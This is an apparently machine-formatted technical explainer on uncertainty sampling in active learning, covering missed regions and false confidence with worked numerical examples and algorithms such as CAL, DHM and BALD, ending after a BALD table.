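# Missed regions and false confidence in uncertainty-based sampling

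## What is uncertainty sampling, and what does it mean to miss a region?

Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples people label. It suits problems where raw examples cost almost nothing but labelling them takes money or expert time. A news archive, for instance, may hold hundreds of thousands of articles, but somebody has to read an article to record its subject. The unlabelled examples form the pool. A query requests the label of one example from the pool or, where a system learns from human preferences, a judgement between two behaviours. Uncertainty sampling is a simple rule that queries the examples on which the current model is least sure of its prediction. According to IEEE's *Active learning*, it is the default strategy and the baseline for every new method.

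Uncertainty sampling selects inputs for labeling when the model is unsure about them, but a model can be wrong without being unsure. A missed region is a whole group of inputs that an early model misclassifies while giving its wrong answers high probability. Uncertainty sampling selects none of these inputs, so the model gets no evidence of its error.

### The query loop

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced the name and standard form of uncertainty sampling. The procedure begins by fitting a classifier to a seed set of a few labelled examples. The learner then applies the classifier to every unlabelled example, finds the b examples whose class is least certain, gets their labels from a human teacher, and fits a new classifier to all the labels collected so far. These steps repeat for as long as the teacher is willing to continue. Ideally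 b is 1, though larger batches save computing time. Any classifier will work if it gives a measure of certainty with each prediction. The hard requirement, as Lewis and Gale point out, is that this measure must be usable even when the classifier has had very few training examples.

With two classes, "least certain" means a predicted probability close to 0.5. With more classes, there are three common scores. In these scores, P(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives to class y for example x, and y₁ and y₂ are the most and second most probable classes under the model.

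- Least confidence is 1 − P(y₁ | x), and the learner queries the example with the largest value.
- Margin is P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x), and the learner queries the example with the smallest value.
- Entropy is −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), with the sum running over all classes, and the learner queries the example with the largest value.

Suppose a model sorts news titles into politics, business and sport, and gives one title the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The least-confidence score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The margin is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, or about 1.30 bits. The maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally probable. The table compares this title with two others.

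| Title | Predicted probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

Least confidence and margin both send title B to the teacher before title A. Entropy reverses the order because it also counts the probability assigned to title A's third class. Ko (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Active Learning* that margin ignores every class below the top two, which loses more information as the number of classes grows. With only two classes, the three scores always produce the same ranking.

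All three scores rank title C last. Each depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it is the same whether the class given 0.98 is right or wrong.

### Why the method is attractive

A learner can need far fewer labels if it chooses which points to query. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* illustrates this with an idealised case in which points on a line are negative below an unknown threshold and positive above it. A learner that labels points at random needs roughly 1/ε labels to bring its error down to ε. A learner that repeatedly queries the middle point and discards the half that the answer settles needs only about log₂(1/ε), or about twenty labels instead of a million when ε is one in a million. Querying near the current decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one class to another, is an attempt to get some of this reduction on problems where an exact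 binary search is impossible.

Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on the titles of 371,454 items from the AP newswire, with 319,463 in the training pool and 51,991 kept for testing. The task was to recognise ten rare subject categories, the most frequent covering about 0.5% of the titles and the least frequent 0.07%. Random labelling is nearly useless at such rates, because if one title in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Each run therefore started with three positive examples drawn at random from the category, then went through 249 rounds of four queries, for a total of 999 labelled titles. Lewis and Gale did ten runs per category, each with a different set of starting examples.

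They measured success by F, which combines precision (the share of titles assigned to the category that belong there) and recall (the share of the category's titles that the classifier finds). For stories about Burma, training on 999 titles chosen by uncertainty gave a mean F of 0.653. Choosing the same number of titles that looked most likely to be about Burma gave 0.201, and training on the whole pool gave 0.464. In most categories, random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it needed 500 times as many.

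The 500-fold figure can only apply to levels of F that uncertainty sampling had reached with about 640 labels or fewer, because the pool held only 319,463 titles. In six of the ten categories, the small chosen sample also beat the entire pool, which should not happen if the training procedure makes good use of data. Lewis and Gale concluded that theirs did not, and suspected their method of selecting words as features. So part of uncertainty sampling's measured advantage came from a classifier that handled large training sets badly. The gain over a random sample of 1,000 titles, which in most cases produced very poor classifiers, does not depend on this flaw.

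### How a region goes missing

The experiment also shows how a classifier could miss a region. Lewis and Gale defined their categories by keyword, and the one for bonds included savings bonds, a corporate bond exchange, the civil rights leader Julian Bond and an ornithologist named James Bond. A classifier that starts with three titles about savings bonds has very little to help it recognise an ornithologist's obituary. An average F over the whole category would not show whether it ever learned to.

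A missed region comes about in four steps.

1. The seed set contains no example from the region.
2. The model extends to the region a label that it learned elsewhere. The label is wrong, and its predicted probability is high.
3. The query rule ranks the region's examples near the bottom of the pool and spends the labels on other examples.
4. No label from the region arrives, so refitting brings in nothing that would contradict the model, and the next round repeats the second step.

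The first step, missing a region in the seed set, can easily happen by chance. A random seed set of 20 examples has a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of missing a region that holds 2% of a large pool.

Many models are confident about inputs unlike any in their training data. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, describe three clusters in a row on a line, where the two outer clusters belong to one class and the middle cluster to another. The seed set has one example from the left cluster and one from the middle. With invented numbers, the clusters could be near 0, 2 and 5, and the first model could be a logistic curve with its boundary at 1, so that the probability of the middle cluster's class is 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−1))). This probability is 0.88 at the middle cluster and 0.9997 at the right-hand cluster. The model is more confident about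 the cluster where it has no labels, and it is wrong there, because the probability in a logistic model depends on how far a point is from the boundary and not on how many labelled examples are nearby. A more flexible classifier could draw a second boundary between the middle and right-hand clusters, but only a label from the right-hand cluster would show that it needs one.

False confidence is high predicted certainty that is wrong and that no label in the region supports. It differs from ordinary errors near the decision boundary, where predicted probabilities are middling. Uncertainty sampling requests labels there, so it tends to reduce those errors until only label noise remains. False confidence also differs from the familiar problem of a learner that keeps querying garbled or ambiguous examples because no model could be sure of them. Those queries teach the model little. A single query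 in a missed region could teach it a great deal, but uncertainty sampling doesn't select examples there.

A learner may still find a missed region later. When a seed set represented its category badly, Lewis and Gale saw "a considerable delay" before their learner began to find further positive examples. Tomanek and colleagues explain that a learner can find an overlooked class by accident when it queries an example that looks like an uncertain case of a class it already knows, and discovery can then be sudden. This is more likely if the classes are similar, and very unlikely if the overlooked class is extremely rare. Whether a region counts as missed therefore depends partly on when the labelling budget runs out.

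Researchers often describe the difficulty in terms of exploration and exploitation. Exploitation uses labels to refine what is already known, such as the exact course of a known boundary. Exploration uses them to sample parts of the input space about which the model has no evidence. Tomanek and colleagues class active learning of this kind as highly exploitative, and attribute missed regions to a process whose only exploration is the seed set. Lewis and Gale had called the same process "inherently exploratory", arguing that a defect in one round's classifier leads to the selection of compensating examples in later rounds. Their description fits defects that show up as uncertainty, but Tomanek and colleagues' description is better for defects that show up as confidence, because these don't lead later rounds to select compensating examples.

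### An early warning and a later name

Lewis and Gale used a single classifier to choose examples, though they knew the risks. In theory, a single classifier underestimates the true uncertainty, and an unrepresentative one biases the selection. Theorists had already proposed a safer procedure, query by committee, which draws two classifiers at random from the version space (the set of all candidate models still compatible with the labels seen) and queries the examples on which the two disagree. But the proofs behind it assumed noise-free labels and a practical way of drawing classifiers at random, and Lewis and Gale thought both assumptions were problematic for real tasks.

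*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) examines a "naive" rule under which a neural network queries wherever its output lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Its objection is that this band measures the uncertainty of one set of network weights and ignores how that set differs from others that would fit the same labels equally well. Standard training adds to the problem because it tends to draw sharp distinctions, leaving the network "overly confident" where it has no data. In the paper's demonstration, the target concept covers two separate areas, and the first random sample contains no positive example from the one on the right. Ten rounds of querying and retraining then deal only with the left-hand area. The paper doesn't use the term "missed region", but it describes the mechanism, and Cohn, Atlas and Ladner expected this failure whenever the initial sample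 overlooks some detail of the target.

*The evidence framework applied to classification networks* (MacKay, 1992) approaches the same defect through probability theory. MacKay argued that a classifier's output should be an average over all possible parameter values, each weighted by its probability given the data. Where plausible networks disagree, this average is closer to 0.5 than the output of the single best-fitting network. A learner that relies on the best-fitting network alone will therefore tend to underestimate uncertainty.

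The name came more than a decade later, from text classification. Tomanek and colleagues credit the term "missed cluster effect" to Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, a study of how to decide whether a classifier is good enough to deploy. The same three researchers defined it in a short follow-up, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. Uncertainty sampling quickly concentrates on the boundary of an early classifier. This does little harm if the relevant documents form one cluster, but if they form several, the learner can miss whole clusters, and recall then falls sharply while precision may stay high. The follow-up reports that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds. Tomanek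 and colleagues later distinguished the missed class effect, in which the learner overlooks an entire class. This is easier to test for because people usually know the number of classes but seldom know the number of clusters.

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, cite the text-classification work and treat the problem more generally as sampling bias, the difference between the distribution of the queried examples and that of the whole pool. A random seed set resembles the pool, but each later example is chosen because it scored as informative under an earlier model. The training set therefore drifts away from the pool and becomes a collection of unusual points, and there is no general reason why a classifier that does well on those points should do well on everything else. Dasgupta and Hsu call this "the most fundamental challenge posed by active learning".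 Removing the bias by querying at random would also remove the benefit of active learning, since the learner would then need as many labels as ordinary training. They object to bias that is left unmanaged, and give an example with four groups of points on a line, in which a learner that always queries next to its boundary settles on the wrong classifier however many labels it requests.

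## How can a learner with unlimited labels stay wrong?

A learner is consistent if its error approaches the lowest achievable in its model class as it gets more labels. Uncertainty sampling can be inconsistent even on very simple data. Dasgupta and Hsu describe a standard counterexample in which the data form four groups on a line.

### Four groups on a line

The model class in the example is the set of threshold classifiers, which label a point x positive if x ≥ w and negative otherwise, so the learner only has to choose w. Dasgupta and Hsu give the share of the data in each group and the errors of two classifiers, but no coordinates. The positions below and the even split of group C are a reconstruction that matches their numbers. Points are spread evenly within each group.

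| Group | Position | Share of data | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 to −4 | 45% | negative |
| B | −3.5 to −2.5 | 5% | positive |
| C | −0.5 to 0.5 | 5% | negative below 0, positive above |
| D | 4 to 6 | 45% | positive |

No threshold can classify everything correctly, because the positive group B lies to the left of the negative half of C. The error depends on where w falls.

| Position of w | Misclassified points | Error |
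|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | left half of C | 2.5% |
| Between B and C | all of B, left half of C | 7.5% |
| At 0 | all of B | 5% |
| Between C and D | all of B, right half of C | 7.5% |

The best threshold lies between A and B. A learner that never gets a label from B has no evidence that the threshold belongs there. The probability that n random seed examples all miss B is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 seeds, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50.

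Suppose the seeds come only from A and D. The learner puts its threshold halfway between the rightmost negative labelled point and the leftmost positive one, then queries the unlabelled point nearest the threshold. If those two labelled points are at −4.4 and 4.2, the run goes as follows.

1. The threshold starts at −0.1. The nearest point is in C, and its label is negative.
2. The threshold moves to 2.05, halfway between −0.1 and 4.2. The nearest point is now the right edge of C at 0.5, which is 1.55 away, while D begins 1.95 away. The label is positive.
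3. The threshold moves to 0.2, and a query there returns a positive label.
4. The threshold moves to 0.05, then to −0.025, and closes in on 0.

After step 2 the learner has one negative and one positive label from C. Every later threshold lies between them, at least two units from B, so the nearest unlabelled point is always in C. If C never runs out of points, the queries stay there "forever", as Dasgupta and Hsu put it. The threshold converges to 0 and the error to 5%, twice the best achievable.

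This outcome depends on how far the threshold moves after a single label, which Dasgupta and Hsu don't specify. If the two seed labels were at −4.2 and 4.4, the first query would be at 0.1 and its label would be positive. The halfway rule would then move the threshold to −2.05, which is 0.45 from the edge of B, so the next query would discover B and the learner would settle between A and B with 2.5% error. Because the layout of A, C and D is symmetrical, a learner that uses the halfway rule and has seeds only from A and D avoids this outcome about half the time. A learner whose boundary shifts only slightly with each label would stay near C in both cases.

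### How confident is the model about B?

Unlike a threshold, a logistic model with its boundary in the same place gives probabilities. With a slope of 2 and a boundary at 0, the model's probability that a point at x has a positive label is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). For a point at −3, in the middle of B, this is 1/(1 + e⁶), or 0.25%. The average over the whole of B is about 0.29%. If B held 500 points, all of them positive, the model would predict one or two positives among them.

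The model's entropy in C is lowest at the outer edges, where it is 0.84 bits. Its entropy in B is highest at the near edge, where it is only 0.06 bits, so any ranking by uncertainty puts every point in C ahead of every point in B.

More labels from C make this worse. As they accumulate on both sides of 0, a steeper curve fits them better. With a slope of 4, the predicted probability that the point at −3 is positive falls by a factor of about 400, from 0.25% to 0.0006%, so the model becomes more confident about B without any labels from B.

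As Dasgupta explains, a learner that keeps the whole version space would not miss B, because the thresholds that fit the seed labels still do not all label B the same way.

### A finite pool turns the miss into a delay

A real pool is finite, so suppose it has 10,000 examples, with 4,500 each in A and D and 500 each in B and C. The learner settles its threshold near 0 after about ten labels from C, but the remaining points in C are still the closest to the boundary, so it queries all of them. Nearly 490 labels in a row agree with its predictions.

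After about 500 queries, the learner has labelled every point in C. The nearest unlabelled points to the boundary are now in B, which begins 2.5 units away, while A and D begin 4 units away. The learner predicts that the points in B are negative, but every label comes back positive.

Even this doesn't change the classifier at once. A threshold at 0 misclassifies every labelled point in B, but a threshold to the left of those points misclassifies the 250 negative points in C. A learner that minimises errors on its labels therefore keeps the threshold at 0 until it has more than 250 labels from B. The threshold then jumps to about −3.7, and the error falls from 5% to 2.5%. The delay is about 750 labels.

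The last 250 labels of this delay depend on how the learner fits its model. Logistic regression penalises confident mistakes heavily. With a slope of 2, each point at the near edge of B adds about 5.0 to the loss, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. A logistic model's curve would therefore start to flatten well before the 250th label from B. The query rule causes the first 500 labels of the delay, so a better response to contradictory labels would not shorten that part.

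Whether the delay matters depends on the budget:

- With fewer than about 500 labels after the seed set, the learner never sees a label from B. The result is the same as with an infinite pool.
- With 500 to 750 labels, the learner has direct evidence of its error, but a minimum-error threshold still doesn't move. The final error is again 5%.
- With more than about 750 labels, the learner recovers.

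The delay also grows with the pool, because it consists of all of C plus half of B, or 7.5% of the pool. For a pool of a million, that is 75,000 labels. With the same proportions, the delay for Lewis and Gale's newswire pool would be about 24,000 labels, far more than their budget of 999. Active learning is attractive when labels are few and the pool is large, which is also when a delay is as bad as a permanent miss.

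Random sampling does better on this example. A random sample of 400 labels contains on average 20 points from B and 10 from the left half of C. The minimum-error threshold is in the better position whenever the sample has more points from B than from the left half of C, which happens about 19 times in 20.

### Clusters that a better model could separate

The model class in the four-group example can't fit the data, but a learner can also stay wrong when its model class can. In the example from Tomanek and colleagues, three clusters lie in a row, and a classifier with two boundaries could label all of them correctly. With no seed from the right-hand cluster, the learner still gives that cluster the middle cluster's label.

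If the clusters are equally large, a third of all predictions are wrong. The class made up of the two outer clusters has a recall of 50%, because the learner finds only one of them. The class in the middle cluster has a precision of 50%, because half of the points assigned to it belong to the other class. If the right-hand cluster is instead a third class, the learner has no labels from it and never predicts it, so recall for that class is zero. In Tomanek and colleagues' experiments on text corpora, the learner often did find what it had missed, but late.

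The classic difficult layout in two dimensions is XOR (exclusive or), in which four clusters sit at the corners of a square and diagonally opposite corners share a label. Suppose the clusters at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) are positive, the other two are negative, and the seed set has one example from every corner except (1, 1). The straight boundary with the widest margin between the labels is x + y = −1. If the classifier is scaled so that the three seeds score +1 or −1, it gives (1, 1) a score of −3. That corner is three times as far from the boundary as the others, and the prediction there is wrong.

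A richer model can remove the false confidence in this case. If the learner also has the product xy as an input, the widest-margin classifier gives (1, 1) a score of −1/3. The prediction is still wrong, but the learner is now less sure about (1, 1) than about any other corner, so it queries there first. Whether uncertainty sampling misses a region therefore depends on how the model generalizes to unlabeled areas, as well as on the layout and the seeds.

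No single query rule suits every layout, so one response is to combine several. In *Online Choice of Active Learning Algorithms*, Baram, El Yaniv and Luz (2004) use a master algorithm to choose among an ensemble of active learners as learning proceeds. The master algorithm uses a bandit method, which divides trials among options whose value is initially unknown. On a range of classification problems, it did almost as well as the best learner in the ensemble and sometimes better.

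The main obstacle was judging each learner's progress during the session. Accuracy on the queried labels can be badly misleading. In the four-group run, the learner predicts nearly every queried label correctly for hundreds of rounds while being wrong about all of B. Baram and colleagues proposed a criterion based on maximum entropy instead.

### Why the learner stops where it does

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, give a general explanation for these examples. The zero-one loss is the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong. It is hard to minimise directly, so learners usually minimise a convex surrogate such as the logistic loss, which has no local minima other than the global one. They show that a learner that trains on the surrogate but selects points near its decision boundary in effect descends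 the zero-one loss, which can have several local minima.

In this version of uncertainty sampling, the learner receives examples in a stream and requests labels only for those in a narrow band around its current decision boundary.

First, they work out what one new label does. The old parameters θ already minimised the total loss on the old examples, so only the new example z pushes them away. The update is

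θ_new = θ_old − P⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_old),

where ℓ is the surrogate loss and P is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. This is a gradient step, and "preconditioned" means that P⁻¹ rescales it.

The second step is to average over the choice of z. If z is a random example from the population, the average push is the gradient of the surrogate loss over the whole population, so random sampling descends that loss.

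Third, they restrict z to the band. The surrogate loss is almost a straight line there, so every example pushes with nearly the same force, positives in one direction and negatives in the other. The average push depends on which label is more common at the boundary. This is also what determines whether a small shift of the boundary would add errors or remove them. In symbols,

E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η ∇Z_r(θ),

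where η is a positive number and Z_r is a smoothed version of the error rate, which approaches the true error rate as the width r of the band shrinks.

We can check this directly in the four-group example. When w moves slightly to the right, positive points at w become errors and negative points at w become correct, so the slope of the error is the density of positives at w minus the density of negatives at w. There are only positives at w = 0.25, so the error falls if w moves left, and only negatives at w = −0.25, so the error falls if w moves right. Both moves lead toward 0. B adds a constant 5% to the error throughout C, so it doesn't affect the slope. To reach the better minimum between A and B, the threshold would have to cross the stretch between B and C, where the error is 7.5%. Mussmann and Liang likewise attribute the failure in Dasgupta and Hsu's example to a local minimum.

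They demonstrated the dependence on the starting point with four clusters in two dimensions, two for each class, in an XOR-type arrangement. The zero-one loss had four local minima. At each one, the classifier misclassified a different cluster, giving error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Every run started from one labelled point from each class. Depending on those two points, uncertainty sampling converged to any of the four error rates.

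Training by random sampling gave about 20% error, because the classifier with the lowest logistic loss isn't the one with the fewest errors. Some runs of uncertainty sampling therefore beat random sampling with unlimited data, though others did much worse. Mussmann and Liang see the same effect in the categories where training on Lewis and Gale's small chosen sample beat training on the full pool, which is compatible with Lewis and Gale's own explanation.

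Mussmann and Liang also ran logistic regression on 22 real datasets, each with 7,000 training and 3,000 test examples. They used 13 seed-set sizes from 2 to 7,000, with ten runs per size, and continued each run until it stopped finding useful new points. Final errors varied widely after small seed sets, and both their mean and spread fell as the seed set grew. On most datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher mean error than random sampling at most seed sizes. These experiments show that the starting point affects the final classifier on real data, but not that missed clusters are the cause, since Mussmann and Liang didn't measure which regions went unqueried.

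The theorems need strong assumptions. The surrogate loss must be exactly linear near the boundary, which holds for a smoothed hinge loss, while the logistic loss adds a small error term. The band must always contain some data, so the proof does not cover the empty gaps in the four-group example, although the argument about slopes works while the threshold is inside C. The regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, must grow at least in proportion to n^(2/3) for a budget of n labels. Mussmann and Liang suggest reading this as a requirement on the size of the seed set. For 10,000 labels, n^(2/3) is about 460, far more than the two seeds in their demonstration.

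Even when all the assumptions hold, the learner is only guaranteed to approach a stationary point, where the slope of the smoothed error is zero. This point may be a poor local minimum. No efficient method can be expected to guarantee the global minimum, because minimising the zero-one loss is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

### When can convergence to the right answer be proved?

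In *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Raj and Bach (2021) prove a stronger result under different conditions. They object that Mussmann and Liang's work lacked a proper convergence analysis, partly because the zero-one loss isn't convex. Mussmann and Liang did prove convergence to a stationary point, so the objection is fair only if "convergence" means reaching the best classifier.

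Raj and Bach assume that some linear classifier labels every example correctly with a margin to spare. Their learner sees examples one at a time and requests a label with probability

1 / (1 + μ|θᵀx|),

where θᵀx is the model's score for example x and μ is a positive constant. After each label it takes a gradient step on the squared hinge loss, which penalises both wrong predictions and correct ones that are too close to the boundary. The probability of an error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n counts all the examples seen, labelled or not.

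The query probability is highest at the boundary, as in ordinary uncertainty sampling, but it never reaches zero. In the four-group example, a logistic model with slope 2 gives a point at −3 a score of −6, so with μ = 1 the learner queries that point with probability 1/7. If the model stayed fixed, the learner would request a label from B about once in every 140 examples, or once in every 17 labels. A rule that always queries the point nearest the boundary would never request a label from B.

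Without this condition, a learner could stay wrong even on separable data. Suppose there are unlimited points in three square clusters of width 0.5: a positive one centred on (0, 1) and negative ones centred on (0, −1) and (10, 2). The line y = 0.3x separates the classes perfectly. A widest-margin learner with many labels from the first two clusters has a horizontal boundary at y = 0, which is 0.75 from their nearest points and at least 1.75 from the third cluster. If it always queries the unlabelled point nearest the boundary, it never queries the third cluster, which it wrongly classifies as positive.

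A larger μ makes the learner concentrate more on its boundary and request fewer labels, but for large μ the error bound grows roughly in proportion to μ². As the method approaches strict uncertainty sampling, the bound becomes too loose to guarantee anything. In one test with 200,000 synthetic examples and μ = 4, Raj and Bach's learner requested about 40,000 labels, a fifth of the total. The examples came from a single Gaussian cloud with a linear boundary through it, so there was no separate cluster for the learner to miss.

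Noise weakens the result further. If a fraction η of the examples violates the margin condition, and η is large enough, the bound gains a term proportional to η that doesn't shrink with more data. In the four-group example, every threshold misclassifies at least 2.5% of the data, and the gap between the good minimum and the bad one is also 2.5 percentage points. A bound with an error term of about this size can't guarantee that the learner ends at the better threshold, even though the learner keeps receiving labels from B.

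Importance weighting does not require separable data. In his lecture slides *Active Learning*, John Langford of Microsoft Research describes a learner that requests each label with some probability p and then counts that example 1/p times in training. He states a theorem that the method is consistent for any rule that keeps p above zero. With p = 1/7 in B, each labelled point there counts as seven, so B regains its 5% share of the training data on average, and the threshold between A and B has the lowest weighted error. If p were only 0.25%, the probability that the logistic model assigns to the positive class at −3, each label from B would count as 400. The learner would wait a long time for one such label, and that single example would then dominate its training set.

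## Would a better measure of uncertainty prevent it?

A predicted probability of 50% can come from two kinds of uncertainty. If ten models all give an example a 50% chance of being positive, the uncertainty is about the label. If five models give it 99% and the other five give it 1%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction is nearly certain and the uncertainty is about which models are right. Researchers call uncertainty about the label given the model aleatoric, and uncertainty about which model is right epistemic.

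Least confidence, margin and entropy are computed from a single model, so they cannot measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that matters in a missed region. One possible remedy is to compare several models and query where they disagree, but its success depends on which models the learner compares.

### Comparing every model that fits

The most thorough comparison covers the whole version space, the set of candidate models that fit all the labels so far. The disagreement region contains every input to which at least two of these models give different labels. The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, receives unlabelled examples one at a time. If an example lies in the disagreement region, CAL queries its label and discards the models that got it wrong. If all the remaining models agree, CAL uses their label without querying the example.

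CAL can check whether the models disagree about a label without listing them. As Dasgupta explains, it can fit the labelled data twice, once with the new example marked positive and once with it marked negative. If neither fit has any errors, the models disagree about the label.

In the four-group data, seeds at −5 and 5 leave every threshold between them in the version space, so the disagreement region runs from −5 to 5. It covers all of B and C and the inner halves of A and D, or 55% of the data. CAL would therefore query any example that arrived from B.

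CAL also needs few labels when its assumptions hold. The bound depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures how much of the data models close to the best one disagree on. For thresholds θ is 2, because thresholds that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the data can disagree only within a share r on each side of it. The lecture notes *Binary Classification* (Jamieson, Cano and colleagues, 2018) show that 2θ log(|H|/δ) labels from the disagreement region are enough to halve the error of the worst surviving model, where |H| is the number of models and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 thresholds and δ = 1%, this is about 46 labels. Nine halvings, or about 415 labels, reduce the error from 50% to below 0.1%, if we ignore a small correction for repeating the argument. The notes' bound for random labelling is about 11,500 labels for an error of 0.1%.

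The proof splits the error of a surviving model into two parts, inside and outside the disagreement region. The outside part is zero, because all surviving models agree there with the best model, and the best model makes no mistakes. The best model makes no mistakes only on error-free data, meaning that some model in the class gets every label right, and no threshold does so on the four-group data.

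Suppose an example at −0.3, in the left half of C, arrives before any example from B. CAL queries it and gets a negative label. Every threshold at or to the left of −0.3 labels it positive, so CAL discards them all, including the best ones. The remaining thresholds, between −0.3 and 5, all label B negative, so CAL treats B as settled and never queries it. The threshold converges to 0 and the error to 5%, as in ordinary uncertainty sampling. The version space never becomes empty, so CAL gets no sign that its assumption is false.

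If an example from B arrives first, its positive label rules out every threshold to the right of it, and CAL ends between A and B with the lowest possible error. B holds 5% of the data and the left half of C holds 2.5%, so B comes first in two runs out of three. Keeping the version space makes missing B less likely, but B is still a missed region in the other third of runs.

The cause is a wrong assumption about the model class. A class that allows up to three boundaries fits all four groups exactly, and CAL would be safe with it. But after the seed labels, two extra boundaries could enclose a group anywhere on the line, so every new example is in dispute. CAL queries all of them, which makes it identical to random sampling until it has labels from both B and the left half of C. This takes about 47 labels on average.

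### Allowing for models that make mistakes

*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) adapts CAL to the "agnostic" setting, where there may be no model that fits the data perfectly. Its algorithm, DHM, keeps a model as long as its error is close enough to the lowest error found so far.

DHM sorts the examples it has seen into a set S, whose labels it inferred, and a set T, whose labels it queried. For a new example x, it does the following.

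1. It fits the best model that labels x positive and the best model that labels x negative. Both must agree with every label in S, but they may make mistakes in T.
2. It compares the error rates of the two models on S and T together.
3. If the difference is larger than a tolerance Δ, it gives x the label of the better model and adds x to S.
4. Otherwise it queries x and adds it to T.

A negative label at −0.3 no longer removes the thresholds between A and B. It counts as one mistake against them, which changes their error rate by 1/n after n examples. B stays in dispute unless Δ is smaller than 1/n. Dasgupta's assurance that the second group "will not be overlooked" applies to DHM but not to CAL.

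The inferred labels in S can be wrong, since even the best model makes mistakes. But every model that DHM considers agrees with S, so a wrong label there shifts all their error rates by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Keeping the inferred examples also gives the training set the same distribution of inputs as the stream, which removes sampling bias.

The guarantee depends on Δ, which Dasgupta and colleagues set to

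Δ = β² + β(√e₊ + √e₋), with β² = (4/n) ln(8(n² + n)N²/δ).

Here e₊ and e₋ are the error rates of the two fitted models, and N is the largest number of ways the model class can label 2n points. For thresholds, N is 2n + 1. With this setting, the best model agrees with every inferred label with probability at least 1 − δ, and the final classifier's error approaches the lowest in the class.

This safety takes many labels. With δ = 5%, β² alone is about 1 after 100 examples, so no difference in error could exceed Δ, and DHM queries every example. On the four-group data, using the true error rates, it would infer its first label only after almost 900 examples. A point at −3 would stay in dispute until about 62,000 examples had arrived, and DHM would have queried about 3,000 examples from B by then. It would have put the threshold in the right place long before that, but in the same way a random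 sampler would.

The cost in labels has three sources:

- **Loose bounds.** Dasgupta notes that the available error bounds are tight only in a few special cases, so the version space stays larger than it should. He tested an ideal tolerance on two ten-dimensional Gaussian classes for which the best linear separator has 5% error. DHM then queried fewer than 70 of 500 examples. The ideal tolerance uses the true best model's error, so it is not available in practice.
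- **Imperfect models.** If the best model has error ν and the learner wants to come within ε of it, the number of labels grows with (ν/ε)². This term is unavoidable for active learners in general, because for any ν between 0 and 1/2 some data distributions force it on all of them.
- **Small regions.** In tests by Dasgupta and colleagues, DHM learned an interval of positive points on a line. It first went through a phase of requesting every label, and the length of this phase was roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the share of the data inside the interval. For a region with 0.1% of the data, 1/p is 1,000.

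After such a phase, DHM does save labels. In a test with 10% label noise and a target interval covering 20% of the data, it queried the labels of 2,141 of the 10,000 examples, and its queries gradually concentrated around the ends of the interval.

Computation is a harder obstacle. For every new example, DHM must twice find the model with the fewest errors. That problem is intractable, which is why ordinary learners minimise a convex surrogate instead. With a surrogate, DHM's proof no longer applies. Dasgupta and colleagues left to future work a version that needs only tractable optimisation.

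### Why an ensemble is not a version space

Comparing a few models takes less computation. Query by committee, for example, draws two from the version space. With seeds at −5 and 5 and thresholds drawn evenly between them, the two models disagree about a point at −3 whenever exactly one threshold falls to its left, which happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Such a committee would soon query B. But it would share CAL's weakness, because after a negative label at −0.3 all the remaining thresholds give B the same label.

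Most practical committees are ensembles of trained models, and training selects particular solutions from the version space rather than drawing from it at random. With the two seeds, logistic regression puts its boundary near 0 every time. If it includes a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so different random starting points produce the same model. Training each model on a different resample of the labels adds some variety, but it creates no labels in B.

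Suppose an ensemble contains logistic models of slope 2 with boundaries between −0.5 and 0.5. At 0, their predicted probabilities of a positive label range from 27% to 73%, so they disagree. At −3, where the true label is positive, the probabilities range from 0.09% to 0.67%, so the models agree on the wrong label. Adding more models with boundaries in the same range would not help.

Neural networks trained from different starting points vary more, because their loss has many minima. But ordinary training does not ensure that they vary in the region where the labels allow different predictions. DHM creates that variation deliberately by forcing one model to label the point at −3 positive and counting the mistakes this causes elsewhere. An ensemble includes such a model only by chance.

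### Bayesian scores

Bayesian methods weight every model by its probability given the labels. The score BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

BALD(x) = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Here p is one model's prediction at x, and H is entropy. The models' shared uncertainty about the label appears in both terms and cancels, leaving only uncertainty about which model is right. BALD is zero if ten models all predict 50%, but about 0.92 bits if five predict 99% and five predict 1%.

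The table gives BALD for two sets of equally weighted logistic models, all with slope 2.

| Boundaries of the models | BALD at −3 (in B) | BALD at 0 (in C) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.0013 bits | 0.11 bits |
| −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0.51 bits | 0.75 bits |

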